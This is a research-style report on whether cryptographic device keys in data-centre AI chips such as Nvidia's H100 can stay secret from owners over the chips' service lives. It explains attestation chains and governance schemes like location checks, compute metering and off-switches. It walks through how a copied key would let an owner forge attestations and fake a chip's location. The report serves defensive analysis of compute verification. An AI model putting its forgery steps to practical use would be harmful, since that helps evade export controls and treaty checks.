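# Can Cryptographic Keys in AI Chips Stay Secret for the Chips' Service Lives?

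## The keys inside an AI chip

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to train or run AI models. One example is Nvidia's H100, part of the company's Hopper generation, which was succeeded by Blackwell. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each H100 a unique secret number called the device key. The chip can use this key to produce an attestation, a signed statement of its identity and the software it has loaded. A remote party can check the attestation without trusting whoever runs the machine.

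Nvidia built this for customers who run sensitive work on other people's computers. Researchers on AI governance want to use the same kind of key to verify compliance with rules on AI computing, for instance by having chips sign reports of their location or workload. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that this changes who the attacker is. Most work on chip security protects the user against outsiders, but here the user may want to cheat and has physical possession of the chip. The signed reports can be trusted only while the device key stays secret.

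### Keys, signatures and certificates

The device key is a private key, a number that its holder keeps secret, and it is paired with a public key that anyone may have. The H100 uses a 384-bit elliptic-curve system, in which the private key is a whole number *d* and the public key is *Q = d·G*, where *G* is a fixed, published point on the curve. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second, but computing *d* from *Q* would take around 2¹⁹² steps with the best methods known for ordinary computers, which is infeasible. An attacker would likely try to steal *d* itself, which is 48 bytes long, instead of computing it.

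A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. In ECDSA, the usual scheme for elliptic-curve keys, the signer first reduces the message to a hash *h*, a short fingerprint that changes if the message changes. The signer then picks a secret number *k* for this one signature, the signature nonce, computes a public value *r* from it, and publishes *r* together with

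*s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n*,

where *n* is a published constant of the curve. The equation has two unknowns, *k* and *d*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can therefore solve for the private key: *d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n*. Good storage for *d* is not enough if the one-time numbers leak.

A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given holder, such as a particular H100. The signer needs a certificate too, and the chain continues up to a root certificate, which is signed with the same key it certifies and which the verifier accepts because it already holds a copy. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that a verifier without the certificate chain knows only that some key signed something. Engineers call whatever must be trusted without further proof the root of trust. The term covers both the maker's root key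 and the small piece of unchangeable hardware and code from which a chip starts up.

### From the maker's key to the chip's

Nvidia has published the outline of its scheme but withheld much of the detail. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed more of it for the H100 by intercepting the traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. They found a chain of five certificates. Nvidia's root certificate is at the top, followed by certificates for the chip model, the "provisioner" that certifies individual chips, the chip's own device key, and the attestation key, which signs the reports.

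According to Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company burns the private device key into fuses on the chip, keeps the public key, and destroys every other copy of the private key during manufacture. A verifier has to trust that Nvidia destroyed those copies, because no test of the chip could rule out another copy elsewhere.

The chip computes the attestation key afresh at each full reset. Gu and colleagues describe the chip generating the key pair by mixing a fused secret with measurements of its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware). The same chip with the same firmware produces the same attestation key each time, and new firmware should give a new one. The chip then uses its device key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, which does most of the signing from then on.

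Nvidia uses a similar layered pattern in its ConnectX-8 network card. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, the lowest key in the chain signs the measurements, and the last two certificates contain hashes of the hardware configuration and the firmware.

The keys differ a good deal in how easily anyone can replace them once the chip is in a customer's building.

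| Key | Where the private key is | Replacement in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Root key | With Nvidia | Possible, but every verifier needs the new root certificate |
| Model and provisioner keys | With Nvidia | Possible in principle; their certificates come with the driver software |
| Device key | In the chip's fuses | None |
| Attestation key | In the chip, recomputed at each full reset | Changes with the firmware, but still derives from a fused secret |
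| Session keys, which encrypt data on its way to and from the chip | In the chip and the driver | Automatic with each new session |

Replacing the attestation key does not fix a leaked device key, because the thief can use the device key to certify an attestation key of his own. The remaining option is for Nvidia to revoke the chip's certificate, whose status verifiers can check through the company's online service. A revoked chip computes as well as before but can no longer prove its identity. Nvidia can also take the milder step of putting a certificate on hold, for which its *GPU Claims* lists a warning. But Nvidia can revoke a certificate over a theft only if somebody has noticed the theft.

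### Where the device key is stored

A fuse on a chip is a microscopic conducting link. A programming current permanently changes its resistance, and the chip then reads changed and unchanged links as ones and zeros. An antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer, and a programming voltage creates a conducting path through it. Both keep their contents without power and cannot return to their earlier state, which makes them suitable for storing a permanent identity. It also means that the secret is physically present for as long as the silicon exists, even while the chip is switched off on someone's workbench.

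Some chips rebuild their key each time they need it instead of storing it. They use a physical unclonable function (PUF), which turns the small manufacturing differences that make each copy of a circuit unique into a number, for instance by reading the pattern in which memory cells settle at power-up. The readings vary slightly, so the chip needs error correction to arrive at the same key every time, and it must handle the rebuilt key like any other secret. O'Gara and colleagues note that PUFs based on memory cells don't protect the rest of the chip against tampering, unlike designs that derive a key from the enclosure around the chip.

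Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips both have a key stored in fuses, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Gu and colleagues conclude that only one small processor in the H100, called SEC2, can reach the device key. They rely partly on Nvidia's patents, and a talk by Nvidia engineers said that a different processor on the chip handles attestation. Gu and colleagues think the difference is immaterial, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It matters somewhat more for the key's secrecy, because outsiders can't be certain which circuit they should assess for resistance to a determined owner. Both Nvidia white papers include "basic" physical attacks, such as listening in on the connections between components, among the threats the design covers, but exclude sophisticated ones.

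Some fuses get their final values after the chip leaves the factory. In an advisory on faulty memory in Hopper chips, Nvidia describes a repair that programs more fuses after sale to permanently disable a bad memory channel. This changes the chip's measurements, which causes older drivers to report a failed attestation even though nobody has tampered with the chip. The repair only adds to what the fuses record and cannot give the chip a new device key.

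### One attestation, step by step

Nertney's white paper sets out the procedure for the H100, and Gu and colleagues fill in what the chip sends. The verifier may be a program in the customer's own protected virtual machine or a remote service that Nvidia runs. Apart from some differences in order, an attestation goes like this:

1. The verifier's software generates a challenge, a random number of at least 128 bits, and sends it to the chip. Nvidia's documents call this number a nonce, but it has nothing to do with the signature nonce *k*. Its purpose is to make recordings useless, since an old report contains an old challenge.
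2. The chip assembles its report. While starting up, it has taken measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and configuration. The report has room for 64 of them, and it also identifies the versions of the driver and firmware. The challenge goes in as well.
3. The chip signs the report with the attestation key. The certificates for the attestation key and the device key come from the chip, the higher ones from the driver.
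4. The verifier checks the signature on each certificate up to the root. For the root it uses its own copy, so that a doctored driver cannot supply a false one. It also asks Nvidia's online service whether anyone has revoked a certificate in the chain.
5. With the public attestation key, the verifier checks the signature on the report. It also checks that the challenge is the right one.
6. The verifier fetches the reference measurements that Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware, checks Nvidia's signature on those, and compares them with the report. If a measurement does not match, the chip is not in the expected state.

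If Nvidia's remote service checks the report, it returns a signed result, and the customer then applies their own policy to decide whether to use the chip. A site with no outside connection can check reports locally, though Nertney warns that its information on revoked certificates may be out of date. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for a single Blackwell chip.

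In commercial use, this exchange happens rarely. Nvidia says it typically happens once, at startup. A regulator who wanted regular proof of a chip's location or workload would need signatures far more often.

### What a copied key allows

Suppose someone has copied the device key out of an H100 and put it on an ordinary server. When the server receives a challenge, it generates an attestation key pair and signs a certificate for it with the copied device key. It then writes a report using the measurements from one the original chip produced earlier, inserts the new challenge, and signs the report with the attestation key.

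All of the verifier's checks succeed. The challenge is fresh, the chain ends at Nvidia's root, and the measurements match the published ones. The signature is valid because it was made with the right key. Nvidia's remote service stores each challenge for 24 hours and rejects repeats for the same device, but this only stops recorded responses, which the forger doesn't need. From then on, the server can answer as if it were the chip, reporting whatever its owner likes, while the real H100 does something else. O'Gara and colleagues warn of this attack, in which someone copies a private key and uses it to report false information.

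To catch the forger, the verifier needs evidence other than the signature, such as two answers under one chip's identity from places too far apart for a single chip to have sent both. If the verifier learns that the key was stolen but not when, any report since the chip left the factory might be a forgery.

The damage from a leak depends on which key is stolen. A stolen attestation key is useful only while the verifier accepts the firmware version it belongs to, and Nvidia can withdraw the reference measurements for an old version. A thief with a device key can impersonate one chip for as long as its certificate remains valid. Theft of Nvidia's provisioner key would do far more damage, because the thief could certify any number of chips that never existed. However, Nvidia keeps the provisioner key, while the device key ships to the customer inside the chip.

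### How long a chip stays in service

O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips last around three years, or that owners move to a new generation every two years. They draw the hopeful conclusion that if each generation fixes its predecessor's known weaknesses, attackers have to keep starting again, and a successful attack loses its usefulness as the old chips go out of use.

The last step is the weak point, because the release of a new generation every two years does not determine when owners switch off their old chips, or whether second owners then switch them on again. The H100 is approaching the assumed limit, if it has not already passed it. Nertney's white paper of July 2023 already treats it as an existing flagship product. Nvidia's revised edition of August 2025 covers Hopper alongside Blackwell, and in June 2026 *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on protected AI computing across CPUs and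 GPUs, still described attestation with a Hopper chip. These documents are only indirect evidence of use, but they suggest that Hopper is not being phased out. Nvidia's memory repair also suggests continued use, since it is meant to let chips with a faulty channel keep operating normally.

It is therefore safer to plan with three years as a minimum service life than to assume that the keys stop mattering by then. If a new generation comes out every two years, a verifier deals with about two generations at a time when chips stay in service for three years, and three or four when they stay for six. In the six-year case, the designers of the oldest chips would have finished the security hardware more than six years earlier. A key also does not expire when the owner writes off or sells the chip. It matters for as long as some verifier accepts its signature, and a leaked key can be used even if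 the original chip no longer works.

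## The compute rules that depend on a chip's secret

Only some rules on AI computing depend on a chip keeping a secret. A regulator who wants to check remotely where a chip is, or what it has been running, needs an answer signed with a key that the chip keeps secret. A rule that a chip may run only with permission doesn't require a secret on the chip, because the regulator signs the permission and the chip checks it with the regulator's public key. The chip's owner gains nothing by reading or even publishing that key. To cheat, he would have to change the key or the circuit that uses it, so this kind of rule depends on the integrity of both rather than on secrecy.

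Chips that report also need integrity, because a chip with altered firmware could sign a false report with its genuine key. But an owner who has copied the key can forge a signed report without altering the chip's circuits or firmware.

### Location checks

According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, US authorities believe that restricted AI chips worth billions of dollars have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. Location checks are meant to reveal such diversions. O'Gara and colleagues describe a check in which servers at known locations, called landmarks, each send the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs the challenge with its own private key, and the landmark times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer arrives a time *t* after the challenge was sent, the chip is at most *c·t*/2 away, where *c*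 is the speed of light. This distance is the radius of a circle around the landmark, and the chip must be where the circles from all the landmarks overlap.

An owner who delays the answer only makes the circles larger, and the regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden country as if it were there. A cheat gains more by speeding up the answer. Internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues, so a verifier may calibrate its estimates against typical delays instead of the speed of light. An owner who rents a private fibre line can then make a chip seem closer than it is, but only to a limited extent, because the answer still has to travel from the chip. With a copy of the chip's key, he can avoid that limit by sending the answer from a computer near the verifier.

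Suppose a company has declared that an H100 is in a data centre 100 km from a landmark, but ships it to a city 2,500 km away. Light in optical fibre covers roughly 200 km per millisecond, so a challenge and its answer need at least 1 millisecond for the declared site and at least 25 for the city. The landmark accepts answers that arrive within 5. As long as the key is secret, the company can have a computer at the declared site receive the challenges, but that computer must forward them to the chip, and the answers come back far too late. If the company extracted the key before shipping the chip, the check goes like this:

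1. The landmark sends a fresh challenge to the declared site.
2. An ordinary server there signs it with the copied key, and the landmark has a valid answer after perhaps 3 milliseconds.
3. Other landmarks time their own challenges. Their circles overlap at the declared site, since the machine that answers really is there.
4. The H100 keeps working 2,500 km away and never contacts the verifier.

Answers from two distant places would expose a copied key, but here the smuggled chip never answers. Tracing the network route doesn't help either, because it leads to the declared site. Signing takes very little computing, so one server could answer for a whole shipment if the company has extracted every chip's key. An inspector who counted the chips at the site would discover the fraud, but remote checks are attractive largely because they save such visits. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that location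 checks of this kind require private keys that the chips' owners cannot read.

### Reports on what a chip has computed

To check compliance with a rule about the amount of computing, a meter on each chip could count clock cycles or something similar, and the chip would sign the count. Someone who steals a chip's key can sign any count for that chip, but hiding a lot of computing takes many keys. If the verifier adds up the reports from all of an owner's chips, and the chips share the work evenly, hiding half of the computing requires forging reports for at least half of the chips. O'Gara and colleagues also list ways to cheat that need no key, such as adding irrelevant calculations to disguise a training run or spreading it over several computing providers.

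Nvidia's current attestation covers the identity and firmware of a GPU (the type of AI chip the company makes), but not what the customer's program does.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a more detailed record. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from its memory to the owner's storage. The moments have to be random, or the owner could swap in false weights just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the weights. The owner must later produce weights that match the hash, together with a transcript of the training data and settings that led to them, and the verifier tests whether the transcript is authentic.

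Shavit gives two ways to keep the hash safe until then. In the first, the chip stores the hash in permanent memory that only the firmware can write to, and an inspector reads it there. This method requires integrity. In the second, the chip signs the hash with its private key, sends it to a server the verifier trusts, and waits for an acknowledgement before resuming work. An owner with a copy of the key could intercept the true hash and send a signed hash of innocent weights instead. Shavit doesn't specify whether the acknowledgement names the hash that the server received. If it does, the chip can detect the substitution, and the owner would also have to defeat the firmware to make the chip resume work.

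Even the version with on-chip storage relies on a secret for one step. An owner might run firmware without logging for months, then install the approved firmware shortly before an inspection. To prevent this, Shavit proposes that chips attest remotely, well before the inspection, that they have installed the approved firmware. A thief with the key could forge that attestation.

Shavit does not expect the chip's defences to hold against a well-resourced owner with unlimited physical access, and therefore adds random inspections. Each inspected chip exposes a forbidden training run with probability *q*, which is the share of the owner's chips that took part multiplied by the chance that a participating chip logged a hash during the period. For a probability *p* of catching the run, the number of inspections has to be at least

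*n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)*.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and a limit of about 10²⁵ operations. Performing that many operations in 30 days would take about 3,800 chips, or 3.8 percent of the total. If chips log a hash every ten days on average, 95 percent of those 3,800 will log at least one in that time, so *q* is about 3.6 percent. It would then take a little over 60 inspections a month to have a 90 percent chance of catching the run; Shavit's table gives 771 a year.

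The inspectors also look for signs of tampering. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide. That may be true of attacks that open the package, but a thief who gets the key without opening it leaves no such damage. The choice between the two ways of storing the hash then matters a great deal, because a log inside the chip can still incriminate the owner after he has stolen the key, whereas he may have forged the signed messages on the server.

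### Encrypted links between chips

Training the largest models takes thousands of chips that exchange data at high speed, so a regulator could also limit how many chips work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. A "fixed set" is a group of chips that can exchange data at full speed only with each other. With an "adjustable cap", each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks other chips' identities before exchanging data with them, and accepts only a certain number of partners. Encrypting everything that leaves the chip would make such limits harder to evade, because a device without the right keys couldn't read the traffic. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the server's main processor. O'Gara and colleagues expect that it would need similar circuits to protect the direct links between chips.

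With a stolen identity key, an unapproved machine can pose as an approved chip and receive the keys for the traffic. A thief may need very few identity keys. Suppose an owner has two clusters of 1,000 chips, each within the limit. To train one model on both, he needs to pass averaged gradients (summaries of how each cluster's training would change the weights) between them. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a small number of compromised devices could bridge the clusters, which could make evasion much cheaper than under rules where the owner has to compromise every chip. To hide a comparable amount of work from metering, he would need hundreds of keys.

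Changing the cap depends on integrity, since the regulator signs the instruction and the chip checks the signature with a public key. The owner can also evade the cap without attacking the keys, either by sending data through the servers' main processors, which is slower, or by using training methods that need less communication.

### Licences and off-switches

An operating licence is a digital permit for a certain amount of computing. Once the chip has used it up, the chip stops or slows down until its owner obtains another. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the authority signs each licence and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change. A serial number on the licence prevents the owner from using it twice, and the chip's identity number prevents its use on another chip. Neither the public key nor these numbers are secret, so to get around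 the limit the owner has to replace the public key, falsify the meter or disable the mechanism that slows the chip down.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, worries that a single mechanism gives the attacker a single target, and proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip. Every block controls a simple but essential function, such as part of the chip's addition or the routing of its data. A block works as follows:

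1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its function is disabled.
2. The block generates a random challenge of 128 bits, which the owner passes on to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that challenge.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its wiring. If the signature is valid, the allowance goes up.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. At zero, the function stops again.

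The chip verifies each licence, and its challenge prevents the owner from reusing an old one. The owner could still reuse a licence by forcing the random number generator to repeat itself, which is another attack on integrity. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 percent of an H100's transistors. Someone who wanted to use the chip without permission would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. Scanning the chip would not reveal a key because the main design stores no secrets.

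Two of the back-up designs do store secrets. In one, the block and the authoriser share a 256-bit key, in case quantum computers break the usual public-key systems. The other uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and every licence must reproduce the 50 that the challenge selects. About 100 licences, which Petrie takes as five years' supply, would reveal up to half of the secret bits. An attacker would then know about 25 of the next 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which would take around 2²⁵ attempts, or one year at one attempt per second.

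That estimate assumes he keeps guessing at the same challenge. If he can request a new one after each failure, his chance of getting any one bit right is three quarters, since he knows half of the bits and guesses half of the others correctly. His chance of getting all 50 right is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million. At two seconds per attempt, he would need around six weeks on average to get a licence that is valid for a month. The licences gradually reveal the secret, even if nobody attacks the chip physically.

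The main design also depends on a secret, a private key, but the authoriser keeps it. Anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests storing it in security modules, requiring several independent parties to cooperate in using it, and having different keys for different batches of chips. These protections are easier to arrange in a guarded building than inside a chip that the suspected cheat owns. The advantage would shrink if the blocks also attested to the computations they had allowed, an extension that Petrie mentions as future work. Each block would then need its own secret, because its attestations would go to a distant verifier.

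Nvidia is not close to adopting any of this. The company said in August 2025 that its chips have no "kill switches" and that nobody should require them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

### One key per chip or one for the whole product line

Every chip in a product line can hold the same public key, since learning it from one chip gives no power over the others. Sharing a private key is far more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that extracting a key costs $100,000 and that an owner wants to cheat with 10,000 chips. Extracting a different key from each chip would cost him $1 billion, probably more than the chips are worth, whereas extracting one key shared by all of them would cost $100,000, or $10 per chip, and anyone he sold the key to would pay less.

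A shared key also makes a theft harder to deal with. Revoking a single chip's certificate leaves other owners unaffected, but revoking a shared key invalidates the key of every honest chip in the line. The verifier also can't treat simultaneous answers from two continents as suspicious if thousands of chips legitimately sign with the same key. Petrie applies the same reasoning within a chip, recommending that any secrets differ from block to block so that scanning one block does not expose the secrets of many.

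Giving each chip its own key doesn't rule out a class break, a discovery that makes every chip of a design cheap to attack. If the cost of extraction falls from $100,000 to $100 per key once somebody has worked out the method, extracting 10,000 keys costs only $1 million.

### Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

The closest commercial equivalent to these proposals is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring service for data-centre chips. The owner's servers run an open-source program that collects data on the chips' health and use and sends it to Nvidia. The service also runs an attestation daily or on demand, but only on Blackwell chips and their successors, Vera Rubin. It monitors Hopper chips, such as the H100, without attestation. Daily attestations would produce about 1,800 signed reports per chip over five years, compared with one per startup in ordinary confidential computing.

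On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some non-US cloud providers that specialise in AI to use its Fleet Intelligence service, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a modest number, since a single frontier developer may train on more than 100,000 H100s. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. It has not said when the requirement will start or exactly how locations will be verified, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

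Whether someone would need a chip's key to fake its location depends on how the location is checked. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed software that estimates a chip's location from network delays and other data. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers also assign their own machines to "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. Measured delays are better evidence than a label the owner chooses. But if the chip doesn't sign the timed response, any computer at the declared site could send it.

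When Nvidia announced the service's general release, it explained that the attestations rely on certificates inside the chip, but not how the chip protects its private keys from its owner. Nvidia leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of the design's scope. That may be reasonable for commercial customers, but in an export audit the possible attacker is the chip's owner.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would legally require some form of verification for exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, one of the bill's House sponsors, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry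 Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its prospects had improved. According to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the last lawmaker whose approval it needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The sources said that the text had changed little.

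The bill doesn't necessarily require a secret in the chip. The House committee's March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism" and lets the Commerce Department choose among the options. The department would have one year from enactment to impose a requirement, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law. New security hardware takes several years to reach production, so if the department chooses signed location checks, it would have to rely on the keys and protections that chips already have.

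## Who the attackers are, how long they have, and what experts expect

A hospital that rents an H100 can process patient records inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to what it runs. This kind of commercial service, called confidential computing, defends mainly against attacks by software, such as a compromised operating system or another customer's program on the same machine.

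Confidential computing mostly relies on trusting people not to attack the hardware physically. Nvidia's white papers cover only "basic" physical attacks. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that users of current trusted execution environments (TEEs) in general must trust both the manufacturer and anyone with physical access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty proposed mechanisms, reports that confidential computing generally treats sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. It also quotes a study by RAND, an American research institute, which says the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

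This limit is reasonable for a commercial service. A cloud company that wanted the hospital's records would have to attack a particular machine while the hospital was using it, and would lose customers if anyone found out. An owner who wants to cheat a regulator faces neither problem. The key is in his own chip, and he can attack it whenever he likes. O'Gara and colleagues therefore want protection that withstands well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and list it among the open challenges.

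### What the attacker can afford

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers:

- Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly attack through software, for instance by modifying firmware or disguising their workloads.
- Well-resourced groups outside government, based in countries that tolerate them, can also attack selected chips physically with equipment that is on general sale. They might use a side-channel attack, which learns a secret from physical effects such as a chip's power use, or a fault attack, which disturbs the chip so that an error exposes a secret or skips a check.
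- States have specialised laboratories for invasive attacks, in which they open the package to read or alter the circuit directly.

Ansari expects that invasive attacks won't scale, because probing thousands of chips one by one would be implausibly expensive even for a state. The survey treats a back door inserted during design or manufacture as the more serious danger from states, since a single success would affect a whole production run. But a state can also use the cheaper methods of the middle tier, and if one of those works, it doesn't need to open thousands of packages.

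Petrie's off-switch design is primarily meant to stop a "clandestine $1B project" outside government from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious goal is to stop a state that has the chips and attacks them openly. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

A billion dollars spread over 10,000 chips is $100,000 per chip. More generally, an attacker with budget *B* who spends *F* on developing a method can break *n* chips if the remaining cost per chip is at most

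*c = (B − F) / n*.

If developing the method costs $200 million of the $1 billion, the defence holds only if breaking each chip then costs more than $80,000. In a class break, each chip costs almost nothing to break once somebody has paid *F*.

States may have far more to spend. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a treaty. They assume opponents with the best capabilities any state has, physical access to the chips, and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. With $5 billion and the same development cost, an attacker could pay $480,000 per chip, so whether chip-by-chip attacks are too expensive for a state depends on the actual cost per chip, which Ansari does not estimate. Scher and Thiergart want safeguards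 to make violations several orders of magnitude more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. They think weaker measures could still help in combination.

### What the attacker risks by getting caught

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts. The names suggest an owner with little interest in cheating, one who would cheat if he could hide it, and one who would cheat even if everyone knew. CNAS argues that the necessary defences depend on the context. If someone can occasionally inspect the chips, it could be enough to make them tamper-evident, so that any interference leaves permanent marks. Without inspections, the chips have to withstand attacks on their own.

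Cryptographers have a model for the owner who needs to hide his cheating. Aumann and Lindell's covert adversary cheats only if the chance and cost of getting caught are low enough. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, applies the model to treaties between rival states. Cheating does not pay if

*p·C > G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* the cost of getting caught and *G* the expected gain. If the probability of detection is 5 percent, getting caught has to cost more than 20 times what the cheat hoped to gain.

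Cankaya argues that an attacker's need for secrecy gives defenders the advantage. Attackers can usually fail repeatedly and need to succeed only once, but a single visible failure would expose a covert attacker. The verifier can therefore keep adding imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

Cankaya also acknowledges that the attacker can rehearse in secret on replicas and use only the attacks that have become reliable, and that a failed check may be due to cheating, a software fault or a stray cosmic ray. A cheat has less to fear if he can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but the agreement won't last long if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. The parties would have to find out in advance which false alarms are normal and agree on how to investigate the others.

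A stolen key also lets an attacker forge reports that pass the signature check, no matter how many they send. Detection then depends largely on whether the theft itself left a trace.

Suppose an owner has taken the keys from 1 percent of his chips, and inspectors examine a random sample for signs of tampering. If every theft leaves marks that the inspectors recognise, examining 300 chips gives them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one theft. If they recognise only one theft in ten, they need to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. If the theft leaves no marks, no sample is large enough, and even a severe penalty deters nobody because the chance of detection, *p*, is zero.

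### The exposure window and the deployment period

The exposure window is the time during which an attacker can observe or handle a module while its key still matters. The deployment period is the whole time the module is in service. For many security products, the exposure window is much shorter than the deployment period, so an attack that takes a week may be of little practical concern. For an AI chip whose owner is the suspected attacker, the two periods are almost the same.

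Three invented cases show how attackers' access to a device can differ. In the first, a thief takes an employee's login token, a small device that signs on its user's behalf, and returns it the same evening so that nobody cancels it. In the second, inspectors visit a foreign facility with a measuring device that signs its readings, use it for an afternoon under their own supervision, and take it home. In the third, a state keeps an AI chip for five years under a treaty that limits what the chip may compute.

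| | Token returned the same day | Device in a supervised inspection | Chip kept for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure window | About 8 hours | About 4 hours, with inspectors present | About 43,800 hours |
| Repeated attempts | As many as fit into a day | Few, and only if the inspectors notice nothing | Almost unlimited |
| Practice on spare copies | Yes, if the model is on sale | Only if the host can obtain the model | Yes, on other chips the state owns |
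| Destructive work | No, the token has to work that evening | No | Yes, at the price of a chip |
| Waiting for new methods | Only to analyse recordings, until the key changes | Only to analyse recordings, until the key changes | Yes, for five years |

If one attempt takes a day and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of yielding the key, the token thief, who gets one attempt, has a 0.1 percent chance of success. The state can try every day for five years, which gives it a chance of 1 − 0.999¹⁸²⁵, or 84 percent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which is wrong if the chip is immune to the method. If the state could work on 10,000 chips at once, it would get about ten keys a day. That might be enough to bridge two clusters, but not to hide much computing from a meter.

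More time also lets an attacker make more observations. An owner who can send his own challenges to the chip can collect more signatures than the regulator requests. At an illustrative rate of one signature per second, the chip would produce 28,800 signatures in the token thief's eight hours and almost 158 million in five years. Whether the extra signatures help depends on how much each one reveals and whether what they reveal can be combined.

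If the token is on sale, the thief can buy copies and spend months preparing, so the short window limits only the final attack. The window still rules out methods that need weeks of measurement on the stolen token or leave visible damage.

A state that has to ruin a chip to read its key gains less than a reader of the table might think. If each chip has its own key, the state gets the identity of a chip that no longer computes. It can't use that identity to hide the chip's move abroad, because no working chip is left to move, but it could use it to pass off an unapproved machine as an approved one. After cutting up a hundred chips, its engineers might also know how to get the key out of the next one without breaking it.

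Waiting helps the owner because the hardware doesn't change. Over five years, he can use every newly published method against circuits that were designed before he bought the chip. Firmware updates can close some gaps, but they cannot replace the secret in the fuses. Ansari cites a related warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that hardware has to be replaced if a cryptographic method built into it becomes obsolete.

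A verifier can reduce the time an owner has alone with a chip without taking it out of service. Cankaya would continuously monitor who enters a data centre and which devices they touch. Scher and Thiergart suggest security cameras and perimeter controls, which they consider technically feasible today. Under such supervision, an owner could possess a chip for five years but have little time to attack it unobserved. Occasional visits are much less effective. If inspectors come every six months, the owner still has about 4,400 hours alone with the chip between visits, some 550 times as long as the token thief has.

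### Expert verdicts on existing chips

The experts who have published on this question are a small, closely connected group. Aarne worked on the CNAS report and, with Petrie, on the flexHEG proposal for secure enclosures. Kulp helped write both RAND's study of the H100 and a more recent report on verifying treaties. Cankaya thanks two other reports' lead authors for their comments. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from several unconnected laboratories would be.

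Scher and Thiergart consider extraction of the chip's private key the main security problem for remote location checks. They find it unclear how well Nvidia has secured the H100's key. They conclude that existing chips are likely insecure against the most capable states, though they say it is difficult to be confident, because the chips do not appear to have gone through extremely rigorous testing and the assumed attacker is the strongest kind. Their conclusion rests on the absence of known tests, not on a successful attack. It would be confirmed if a university laboratory extracted a key from a current chip on a modest budget, since the most capable states can do more than a university. A well-funded attempt that failed would count against it.

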